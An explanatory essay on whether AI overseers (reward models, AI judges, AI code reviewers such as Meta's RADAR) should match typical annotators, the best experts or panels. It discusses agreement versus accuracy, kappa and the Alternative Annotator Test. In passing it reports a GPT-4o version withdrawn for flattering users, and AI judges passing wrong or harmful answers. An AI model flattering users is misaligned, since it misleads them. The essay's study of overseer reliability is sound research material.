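# Should an AI overseer be held to the typical human standard or the best human standard?

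## AI overseers and the people they are compared with

An AI overseer is an AI system that judges the work of other AI systems, or of people, in a role that people used to hold. Some overseers are reward models, which are trained on human or AI preferences and produce scores that developers use to train another model. Others are AI judges, which are general-purpose language models asked to score work, compare it, or pass or fail it. Still others review papers, essays or code. People used to do nearly all of this judging, and researchers still mostly treat human judgement as the reference standard. But human judgement is slow and expensive, and people often disagree about the same item. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) traces the rise of AI judges to those limits. The verdicts of AI judges now help to rank models, reward them in training and filter the synthetic text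 they learn from.

Anyone who gives an AI system an oversight role must first decide how good it has to be. The natural answer, "as good as a human", could mean as good as an ordinary annotator (a person paid to label or rate items), the best specialist available, or several people who have settled their differences.

### Three jobs

Contractors used to supply the rewards in training. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 people through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test, and had them rank its models' answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then trained a reward model to predict those rankings. A language model can now do the scoring directly. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a small model on medical and scientific questions with rewards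 from an AI judge. The judge scored each answer against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. They tried five judges, and the choice of judge alone produced a substantial spread in the trained model's results.

In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical language models, an AI judge makes up to 30 rubric decisions on each answer. To learn how far they could trust the judge, the developers had two separate groups of physicians mark the same material. One group had 90 members, 80 of them residents (doctors still in training). The other had 45, all attending physicians (the rank above resident) or higher. The developers use the agreement between the two groups as a realistic reference point for the judge.

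Some AI overseers review work before it is accepted. At Meta, engineers read each other's code changes before they enter the shared codebase, but AI coding tools have raised the number of changes per developer by about half in a year, and reviewers have fallen behind. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's response, a system called RADAR. It sorts changes by who or what wrote them, estimates each one's risk with a separate model, and passes the safer ones to a language-model reviewer. That reviewer may accept a change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and it has found no bug, security hole or other listed risk. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Engineers later reversed these changes at a third of the rate of others, but RADAR takes only lower-risk changes, so the difference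 doesn't show that it reviews better than people do. PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library, now has a similar system called GreenLight, which lets an AI reviewer approve changes by the project's own maintainers but leaves the risky ones to people, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

Some AI reviewers only advise. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers that reached full review at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, received an AI review. The organisers had the AI give no score or recommendation and kept every human reviewer. In the paper's survey, 47 percent of the responding committee members agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49 percent agreed that it had overlooked points a human would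 probably have caught. A reviewer with this record is useful as an adviser. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a similar arrangement at the company, in which a team of AI agents comments on nearly every code change and a person decides whether to approve it. The choice of human standard matters most where the overseer's verdict takes effect on its own, as it does in RADAR and in nearly all training.

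### How a reward model learns from choices

Ouyang and colleagues removed the last layer of a language model, the one that produces words, and trained what remained to put out a single number for a prompt and an answer. Their contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs with a winner and a loser. For every pair the reward model scores both answers. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model then turns the two scores into a forecast of the contractor's choice. It assumes, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, that each answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of those strengths. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the forecast is

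P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50 percent chance of being the one the contractor prefers. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of two points raises it to 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the contractor preferred, which penalises confident wrong predictions most. The trained reward model then takes the contractors' place. It scores the answers the language model writes, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that score well.

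This procedure trains the reward model to predict the labeller's choice, without checking whether the chosen answer is correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that reasonable annotators may disagree and that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A reward model that learns from such a labeller will score the confident wrong answer higher, and doing so will lower its training loss. A choice between two answers also combines every consideration into one verdict, so it does not show which parts of an answer were right. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with rubric judging of the kind Liu and colleagues used, in which the judge marks a single answer on each criterion and the reward is a weighted sum of the marks.

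### The typical, best and panel standards

Suppose five people grade the same set of answers, and the correct grades are known from another source. The graders are right 62, 70, 74, 78 and 90 percent of the time. An AI judge grades the same answers and is right 79 percent of the time.

Under the typical standard, the overseer must do at least as well as an ordinary member of the group it replaces. The five people average 74.8 percent, so the judge passes, and it also beats four of the five. Under the best standard, the overseer must do at least as well as the most skilled people available for the task, and the judge falls short by 11 points. Under the panel standard, it must match the verdict that several people reach by vote, weighting or discussion. How often a vote among these five would be right depends on how much their mistakes overlap, so their separate scores are not enough to determine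 whether the judge passes.

Two developers could therefore report correct figures and still disagree about whether this judge outperforms human graders. The typical standard also changes with the pool of graders. If a screening test removes the weakest grader, the average rises to 78 and the judge still passes, barely. If it removes the two weakest, the average rises to 80.7 and the judge fails. In *ClinConsensus*, the typical physician is a resident in one group but not in the other.

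Researchers use all three standards, though they rarely label them as such. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests AI systems for undesirable behaviour, using an AI judge to spot violations of a rubric. The judge gave the same verdict as a human annotator in 86.7 percent of comparisons, and the human annotators matched each other in 88.9 percent. The developers concluded that the judge is about as consistent with people as people are with each other, which is in effect the typical standard. King and Worthington (2026) applied the best standard in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They chose to compare AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that journal editors and authors had judged to be unusually good. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), on how chatbots respond to users who show signs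 of psychosis, applies a panel standard. It scores three AI judges, and a majority vote among them, against a human consensus.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

The five-grader example assumed that the correct grades were known. Most studies have only a reference label, which is the verdict they score the overseer against, whether or not it is correct. This verdict usually comes from a person. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) notes that human annotations are "frequently regarded as the 'ground truth'". Strictly, ground truth is the correct answer, established by something other than the opinion being tested. Accuracy is the share of items on which a judge matches the ground truth, while agreement is the share on which it matches someone else's verdict.

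The two can come far apart. Take two annotators, Ann and Ben, who each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 75 percent of the time and whose errors are independent. They agree when both are right (0.75 × 0.75, or 56.25 percent of items) and when both are wrong (0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25 percent), which makes 62.5 percent in all. A flawless judge agrees with each of them only when that annotator is right, so it cannot get above 75 percent with either. A judge that repeats some or all of Ann's mistakes does better with Ann:

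| Judge | Accuracy | Agreement with Ann | Agreement with Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Makes half of Ann's mistakes and no others | 87.5% | 87.5% | 68.8% |
| Copies Ann exactly | 75% | 100% | 62.5% |

Even averaged over both annotators, the exact copy has a higher agreement rate than the flawless judge, 81.3 percent compared with 75 percent. A developer who picked a judge by its agreement with these two people would therefore pick the exact copy, which is the worst judge in the table.

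Raw agreement has a second defect, which is that some of it comes free. If 90 percent of code changes deserve approval, two reviewers who each approve 90 percent at random, without reading anything, will agree on 82 percent of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each gave verdicts at their usual rates regardless of the item. Kappa is 0 for the two careless reviewers and 1 for perfect agreement. If half the correct answers are yes, and Ann and Ben each wrongly say yes as often as they wrongly say no, their chance agreement is 50 percent and their kappa is 0.25. The *EUDAIMONIA* figures, converted to kappa, are 0.71 between judge and human and 0.76 between humans.

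Correcting for chance agreement can lower an AI judge's score considerably. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI judges on several benchmarks, including MT-Bench, where the reference labels are experts' preferences between two answers. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the experts 84.8 percent of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.49. Part of the gap arises because the raw figure excludes comparisons that the experts called a tie. On JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct, the same model had a kappa of 0.88. A middling kappa against people's preferences is therefore weak evidence that a judge is bad at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, although the two benchmarks contain different questions, so the comparison does not prove that the experts were at fault on MT-Bench.

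Kappa corrects for luck but doesn't solve the copying problem, since the exact copy of Ann has a kappa of 1 with her. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared 11 language models with human annotators on 20 datasets and acknowledged that people and models may appear aligned "simply because they are affected by similar biases." On graded ratings, every model they tested correlated better with non-experts than with experts. They speculate that models and non-experts both rely on surface features of a text.

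The way researchers compare AI judges with people can also favor the judge. A common method scores the AI judge against the median of several people's ratings, but scores the people against each other one by one. A median is steadier than a single rating, so the judge gets an easier target. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) corrected this by scoring each human rater against the median of the others. The best judges from the original studies then scored below the human baseline overall on three software-engineering benchmarks. He, Shan and colleagues also doubt that qualities such as the conciseness of a code summary have a single correct rating. Where no such rating exists, accuracy has no meaning and researchers can measure only some form of agreement.

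### Training labels and the bar for acceptance

People discussing human standards often treat two decisions as one: whose labels the overseer learns from, and whose performance it must match before anyone relies on it.

OpenAI's early work on summaries mostly concerns which labels to train on. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that paid labellers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. By that measure, the labellers were no worse a source of labels than the researchers. Taking the most common verdict of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. These figures are reasons to train on one set of labels rather than another, but they do not establish how good the resulting reward model has to be.

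InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on 72.4 percent of the time, about as often as those labellers agreed with one another (72.6 percent). This appears to meet the typical human standard, but the test used nearly the same people as the training, so a model that had learned habits peculiar to them would score higher. Accuracy fell to 69.6 percent on labellers whose choices the models had not seen.

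A developer can train an overseer on ordinary annotators' labels and still refuse to use it until it matches the best expert. Whether it can reach that standard depends partly on whether the annotators' mistakes are random or systematic. An AI judge that works from a written prompt may need no new labels for its task, but somebody still has to decide when it is good enough to use. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, measures the reliability of a single reviewer separately from that of the reviewers' average grade. The AI judge would replace a single reviewer, but the developers check it against the average grade. Their main criterion is the alt-test, a statistical procedure for deciding whether a judge can stand in for one such reviewer. They also compute kappa on the pass/fail decisions, because a judge that is uniformly too strict can rank the answers correctly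 and still fail some that deserve to pass.

On the bar for acceptance there are five main positions:

- An overseer is good enough when it does as well as an ordinary member of the group it replaces.
- It must do as well as the most skilled people available for the task.
- It must match the verdict that a panel of people reaches together.
- Where reasonable people differ, it should reproduce the spread of their judgements instead of any single verdict.
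- Developers should test it against the truth and stop using human performance as the bar.

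## The case for the typical annotator

A company with 100,000 answers to grade will usually give the work to contractors, students or crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online), because specialists are few and expensive. An AI judge that takes over the job replaces these workers. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) base a statistical test on this substitution argument in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They argue that researchers who want to use an AI judge should show that it is a better choice than recruiting another human annotator, after allowing for what each costs. On this view, how well the best person in the field would grade matters only if that person would otherwise be doing the grading.

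A higher standard can make the grading worse. Suppose the contractors are right 75 percent of the time, the AI judge 80 percent, and the best available expert 92 percent, but the expert only has time to grade a few hundred answers. A developer who waits for a judge as good as the expert keeps using the contractors in the meantime. They misgrade 25,000 of the 100,000 answers, 5,000 more than the judge would have.

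This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If the judge's 20,000 mistakes share a bias, they could do more damage in training than 25,000 with no consistent bias. The calculation also assumes that people would otherwise do the judging. Reinforcement learning can require far more verdicts than any company would pay people to give, in which case the alternative to a mediocre judge may be to train in some other way, or not to train on that task at all.

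A separate argument applies to jobs that measure what people like. If a developer wants to know which of two chatbot replies users will prefer, the users' own choices settle the question, and a linguist who favours the other reply is a poor guide to them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) calls human preferences "a direct measure of a chatbot's utility" in open-ended conversation. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader claim that human judgement defines the correct label in tasks with no independent answer to check against, such as rating the quality of a response. On this view ordinary annotators are the right people to ask, not a cheaper substitute for experts. But people can like things that are bad for them, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.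 The argument also gives ordinary people no special authority on questions of fact, such as whether a medical answer is true.

### Agreement as the usual justification

The common way of showing that an AI judge meets the typical human standard goes back to MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and collected answers from six chatbots. They had 58 people, mostly graduate students, vote on which of two answers was better, and had GPT-4 do the same. On the opening questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen voter 85 percent of the time, while two voters agreed 81 percent of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66 and 63 percent. Zheng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 matched human preferences as well as people match each other's.

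Their other experiments show how little this result covers. On ten maths questions, GPT-4 with the standard prompt accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. The number fell to 3 when GPT-4 first worked out its own answer and was shown it while judging. The voters also made mistakes. When voters disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation, and in 34 percent of cases they were willing to switch. Voters' mistakes may therefore explain some of the disagreement that lowered GPT-4's score, though some voters may have given way to a fluent explanation. In Norman and colleagues' tests in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, a far stronger model, agreed with the MT-Bench experts no more often than GPT-4 had three years earlier. The two teams may have calculated agreement differently, but the lack of improvement probably has more to do with the voters than with the models.

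At about the same time, Lee and colleagues at Google replaced paid annotators with a language model in *RLAIF* (2023). They had the model choose the better of two answers and used its choices to train a second model. Human raters liked the second model's summaries about as often as those from a model trained on human choices. This is better evidence than an agreement rate because the raters judged the finished model's output.

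Developers still rely on agreement in 2026. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, the judge agreed with people nearly as often as they agreed with each other. A second study, added since, looks at each rule separately. Over all nine rules, the judge agreed with annotators 82 percent of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 87 percent of the time. On the rule against flattery, the rates were 70 and 90 percent. These figures are rough, because each rule had only 20 pairs of human labels, but a judge can evidently look typical on average and be much worse than people at one part of the job.

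Some developers accept AI judges that fall below the typical human standard. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) concerns AI agents that imitate users and recommend design changes. Its judge has a kappa of 0.48 with the majority vote of expert annotators, while the experts' average kappa with one another is 0.724. The developers treat 0.724 as the ceiling and describe the judge as reaching 67 percent of human agreement. A newer model reached 0.591. Both judges fail the typical standard because they agree with the experts less than the experts agree with each other, even though a majority vote is easier to match than an individual's judgment.

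### The Alternative Annotator Test

A gap of a few points between two agreement rates might be luck, and nobody has settled how small it has to be. Calderon and colleagues designed the Alternative Annotator Test, or alt-test, to give a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled. The researcher then does the following:

1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, work out how closely that person's label matches the labels of the remaining annotators, and how closely the AI judge's label matches them. If the labels are categories, the score is the share of remaining annotators who gave the same label.
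2. Count how often the judge is at least as close to the others as the left-out annotator is, and how often the annotator is at least as close as the judge. A tie counts for both.
3. Subtract a cost allowance, ε (epsilon), from the annotator's figure, because human labels cost more. The recommended allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained workers or students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge wins if its own figure is higher than the reduced one by more than chance would explain.
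4. Repeat this for every annotator, and tighten the threshold for a win to make up for running several tests.
5. Pass the judge if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

In symbols, if ρ_judge and ρ_person are the two figures from step 2, the judge has to show that

ρ_judge > ρ_person − ε

Suppose an AI judge and three graduate students, Carla, Dev and Emma, mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail. On 12 answers, the judge disagrees with all three students. On another 12, Carla disagrees with the judge and the other two students. Dev is the only one to disagree on 5 answers, and Emma on 3.

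When Carla is left out, she is closer to the other two students on the 12 answers where only the judge disagreed, and the judge is closer on the 12 where only Carla did. The other 76 are ties, so Carla and the judge are each at least as close as the other on 88 percent of the answers. The table gives the results for all three students with the allowance for skilled annotators. The p-value is the probability of a result this good for the judge if its true figure only equalled the student's figure after the allowance is subtracted.

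| Left out | Judge at least as close | Student at least as close | p-value at ε = 0.15 | Corrected threshold | Judge wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 88% | 88% | 0.0015 | 0.009 | Yes |
| Dev | 88% | 95% | 0.026 | 0.018 | No |
| Emma | 88% | 97% | 0.058 | 0.027 | No |

The judge beats one of the three students, so it fails. Without the correction for multiple tests, it would also have beaten Dev at the usual cut-off of 0.05 and passed.

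The allowance matters even more. The same judge beats all three students at 0.2 and none at 0.1, so it passes if the researcher describes the students as experts and fails if the researcher describes them as crowd workers. Calderon and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data when they varied the allowance for four of their models. Almost everything passed above 0.3 and failed below 0.05.

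Calderon and colleagues give the judge the largest allowance against the best annotators, reasoning that replacing experts saves the most money and that unreliable annotators call for a stricter test. That makes sense for a researcher on a budget, but a hospital might want the opposite. The procedure lets users choose a smaller allowance, or require more wins, where mistakes are serious.

They ran the test on ten datasets with six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and two small open models from Meta and Mistral. The open models could not process images, so they were tested on only eight of the datasets. The results below are zero-shot, meaning the prompt contained no worked examples.

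| Dataset | Task | Annotators | ε | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB-S | Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Sentiment about food, service, noise and ambiance | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| Framing | Yes/no questions about climate articles | 4 skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Lesion | Features of skin lesions in photographs | 6 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
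| 10K Prompts | Quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| WAX | How two associated words are related | 8 crowd workers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen | Emotional support in replies to queer youth | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| KiloGram | Descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |
| MT-Bench | Which of two conversations is better | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| SummEval | Quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |

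That makes 25 passes out of 56. A model could pass a task overall and still do poorly on parts of it. On the skin lesions, for example, all the models passed on colour-related features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

No model passed on MT-Bench, the dataset that made agreement the usual justification, but this doesn't show that the models were worse judges than the experts. MT-Bench supplied only three experts with about 80 items each, and most items had only two labels, so the test usually compared the model with a left-out expert by how well each matched one other person. GPT-4o matched at least as well as the left-out expert on 77 percent of items.

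The failures on SummEval arose because, when rating whether summaries were consistent with their source, most of the models gave the top mark about 30 percent of the time, while the experts gave it 89 percent of the time. Mistral's model, which also gave mostly top marks, had the best average in the alt-test over the whole dataset, although its ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that gave every summary a 5 for consistency would pass, because it would tie on nearly every item. They propose giving more weight to items with rare labels. With four worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed on SummEval, but nothing the researchers tried produced a pass on MT-Bench.

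### The test in use

Researchers have taken up the alt-test quickly. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), a study of how language models check the assumptions behind a question, used the test with three graduate students and an allowance of 0.15. The judge was at least as close as one student to the other two on 93 percent of items, and that student was at least as close as the judge on 85 percent. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to 631 German students' answers in economics and medicine. Language models passed on 90 of 103 marking criteria.

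The case for replacing the graders is weaker than that makes it sound, because on some criteria the graders barely agreed with each other. On one criterion, about the conclusion of an economics answer, their agreement after correction for chance was 0.035, which is close to none. Baumartz and colleagues claim only that a model can take a grader's place without lowering agreement, not that the marks are valid. They also tried about fifty combinations of model and prompt on each task. The correction in step 4 accounts for the number of annotators but not the number of judges tried, so the best of fifty will sometimes pass by luck.

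The alt-test also requires each annotator to label at least about 30 items, which many projects can't arrange. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 people rate 10 pairs each, far too few to compare the judge with each person separately, so it reported only how often, overall, the judge did at least as well as the left-out person. Omar and colleagues, who include all three designers of the alt-test, have removed this requirement. Their version takes three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the judge's, and measures how much disagreement among the three increases. By default, the judge passes if the data show an increase of less than 10 percent. Because the replaced label could have come from anyone in the pool, this test holds the judge almost exactly to the typical human standard.

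The test is hard even for recent models. Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings, or 95 when each used its best prompting method. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets. In 49 of the 71 passes, the model's label raised agreement among the three, so it was a better addition than another person from the same pool. On four datasets, no model passed. On one of these, Loneliness, human agreement was 0.90, and adding the best model's label with the standard prompt lowered it to 0.61.

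### Why the majority vote gets a perfect score

Calderon and colleagues prove that when labels are categories, the ideal judge always gives the annotators' majority label. On every item, this judge is at least as close to the remaining annotators as the left-out annotator is, whoever that annotator is. If the left-out annotator chose the majority label, they tie with the judge. If they chose another label, the majority label had at least as many supporters as theirs. Leaving them out removes a supporter from their label and none from the majority's, so the judge is closer. For numerical ratings scored by squared error, the ideal judge gives the average rating.

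The majority can be wrong. Suppose five reviewers read a code change, four approve it, and the fifth finds a security hole. An AI judge that also finds the hole does badly on the basic test. When one of the approvers is left out, that approver agrees with three of the remaining four reviewers, while the judge agrees with only one. The judge therefore loses to all four approvers, and it ties with the reviewer who found the hole. A judge that misses the hole ties with the four approvers and beats the fifth reviewer. So a judge that knows more than its annotators scores lower whenever that knowledge leads it to disagree with the majority.

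How much this matters depends on how often the majority is wrong. Omar and colleagues could check this on one of their datasets, which consists of small photographs with known correct labels. The average annotator was right 94 percent of the time. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the typical standard selects accurate judges where annotators are nearly always right, but the result may not carry over to much harder tasks, such as finding security holes.

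Calderon and colleagues offer two variants that rely less on the majority. In one, a trusted expert labels a sample, and the test compares how well the judge and non-experts match those labels. The bar for acceptance is still non-expert performance, so the judge can pass easily if the non-experts are weak.

The second variant is for claims that an AI system outperforms people. It uses known correct answers as the reference and sets the allowance to zero. In their example, an AI system scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The system beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people, so it fails. This variant does reward a judge that is right when the majority is wrong, but it requires the correct answers, and researchers usually turn to annotators because they don't have them.

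### Judges that agree with people more than people do

A judge that agrees with people more often than they agree with each other has met the typical standard with room to spare. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, are less sure that this is good news. They had 54 models score 1,994 AI-written answers by comparing each with a correct answer, and three expert annotators did the same. Only 36 models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average scores. For those, they calculated how far each model's agreement with people lay from people's agreement with each other:

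z = (model's average kappa with the annotators − annotators' average kappa with each other) / standard deviation of the annotators' kappas

They call a model human-like if z is between −1 and 1, and super-consistent if z is above 1. Twenty-three models were human-like and four were super-consistent. The other nine agreed with people too little to be either.

The super-consistent models may identify the correct verdict more reliably than any one person, or they may miss subtleties that lead careful people to disagree. Han and colleagues say they can't tell which from their data. The theorem about majority votes may explain why. A model that reproduces the consensus, mistakes included, will agree with each annotator more than the annotators agree with each other, but so will a model that makes no mistakes, as the flawless judge did with Ann and Ben in the earlier example. A developer who insists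 on a human-like judge could therefore reject the most accurate one.

The four super-consistent models are weak evidence. Their kappas ranged from 0.804 to 0.813, and one of the human-like models scored 0.806. The standard deviation comes from only three pairs of annotators, and widening the human-like band to 1.5 standard deviations eliminates the super-consistent group.

### Careless annotators

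If the annotators are careless, an AI judge can meet the typical standard by being just as careless. Defenders of the standard respond that researchers should choose better annotators. Calderon and colleagues recommend experts wherever possible, and at least highly trained crowd workers otherwise. They also want researchers to publish how well the annotators agreed, so that readers can spot a weak group. In SummEval, crowd workers' ratings matched the experts' poorly, and the alt-test used only the experts' ratings.

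This works fairly well against random carelessness, because people who click without reading don't agree with each other. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that answered at random began to pass only when human agreement fell below 0.1. They advise against using the test unless agreement is at least 0.2. That rule is a problem for the argument from preferences, which relies on ordinary people to define the right answer. In most of their datasets of people's preferences between AI outputs, agreement was below 0.2, so there was little agreement for a judge to match.

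Carelessness is harder to catch when annotators share it. If every annotator skims and favours the longer answer, agreement will be high, and a judge with the same habit will pass. Omar and colleagues concede that their test cannot detect errors that the judge shares with the annotators. A different group of annotators helps only if they don't have the same habit.

Whoever chooses the group may also be tempted to pick a weaker one, since that makes a judge look better. Calderon and colleagues admit that their procedure can't fully prevent this. Even an honest choice can change the verdict. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, Omar and colleagues found four models that could replace an annotator from the whole pool. When they repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, only one of the four passed in all of them.

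The substitution argument implies that the AI judge should be compared with the people who would actually get the job. If a hospital would otherwise have attending physicians check a chatbot's answers, the judge has to match a typical attending physician, and outperforming residents is not enough. The typical standard is already demanding for work like this, and it differs from the best standard only in whether the judge must match the middle or the top of a select group.

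## The case for the best expert

People who favour the best standard argue that when ordinary people judge skilled work, they often measure something different from what experts measure. Someone who can't tell whether a diet plan is safe may rate its tone instead, and averaging a thousand such ratings gives a very precise measure of tone, which doesn't show whether the plan is safe. The typical standard is easiest to defend when ordinary people and experts measure the same thing and experts are only more precise, because a developer can then get a good measurement by averaging the ratings of many cheap annotators.

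### Two panels and 1,600 summaries

The clearest evidence comes from SummEval, one of the two datasets on which no model passed the alt-test without worked examples. Sixteen systems each summarised the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated all 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had an AI judge rate them too and compared its ratings with each panel's average. The judge was a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. In the table of correlations below, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

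| Quality rated | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowd worker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A developer would think this judge fairly good after checking it against the experts, but useless after checking it against the crowd. The judge's weakness doesn't explain the gap, since the experts' average predicts the crowd's ratings no better than the judge does. A larger model doesn't close the gap either. Narayanan tried six sizes of Qwen2.5, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest. From smallest to largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

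Each crowd worker agreed well with the other four, so they weren't clicking at random. Narayanan found that the system that wrote a summary explained 18 to 34 percent of the variation in the experts' average ratings, but only about 1 percent of the variation in the crowd's, which is what chance would produce. The article being summarized explained 11 to 16 percent of the variation in the crowd's ratings, well above chance. So the crowd workers were responding to something that all sixteen summaries of an article had in common, possibly how interesting the story was, though nobody has established that. Anyone who used their ratings to pick the best of the sixteen systems would be picking almost at random, and hiring more such workers wouldn't help.

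Researchers have a standard check for bad annotators, and both panels pass it. The check is reliability, the correlation to expect between a panel's average and the average of a second panel of the same kind. For coherence it is 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd. A common correction then estimates how well the judge would match the panel if the panel's ratings contained no noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √reliability

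This correction raises the judge's correlation with the experts on coherence from 0.57 to 0.64, and with the crowd from 0.030 to 0.033. It can remove only the effect of random disagreement, and the crowd workers had little of that. If five teachers grade essays by handwriting, correcting for their few disagreements only gives a better estimate of how good the handwriting is.

Under the typical standard, Narayanan's judge fails badly if it would be replacing crowd workers, because it correlates with their ratings at about 0.04, compared with 0.62 for a typical crowd worker. To pass, it would have to learn to reproduce ratings that can't distinguish a good summariser from a bad one, which is a serious problem for the typical standard.

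The study covers one dataset, one family of models and one style of prompt. The experts also rated in two rounds and could see each other's first scores during the second, while the crowd workers rated once and alone. This difference in procedure could explain some or all of the gap. Narayanan claims only that the two panels are not interchangeable, not that the experts are right, and warns against concluding that crowd workers do poor work. The test will be hard to repeat because, of the 13 datasets Narayanan examined, only SummEval keeps two separate panels' ratings of the same items in enough detail.

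Narayanan points to an older precedent in machine translation. In 2021, Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark the errors in machine translations and compared the results with crowd workers' scores. The two methods ranked the translation systems very differently, and some automatic metrics agreed more closely with the professionals than with the crowd workers. The pattern has now appeared in two fields, although in this study too the groups differed in procedure as well as skill, since the professionals marked individual errors and the crowd workers gave overall scores.

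### What experts notice

An earlier study in dietetics and mental health collected experts' reasons for their judgments, which can show what they saw that other people missed. Correlations don't show this. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 questions in each field for *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* and had two OpenAI models answer them. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each question in their own field and explained why. GPT-4 did the same. The researchers later put the questions to ten lay people per field.

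| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 with experts, told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay people | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 with lay people, told to act as an expert | 76% | 76% |

GPT-4 agreed with lay people more than with experts, and telling it to act as an expert brought it a little closer to the experts. These results are rough because there were only 25 questions in each field, and the reasons for the disagreements are more informative. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the person what disorder they probably had, based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often let such problems pass. It also tended to rate the more detailed answer as clearer, whereas psychologists worried that too much detail could overwhelm a client. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that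 GPT-4 leaned towards lay opinion because developers train models mostly on lay people's preferences.

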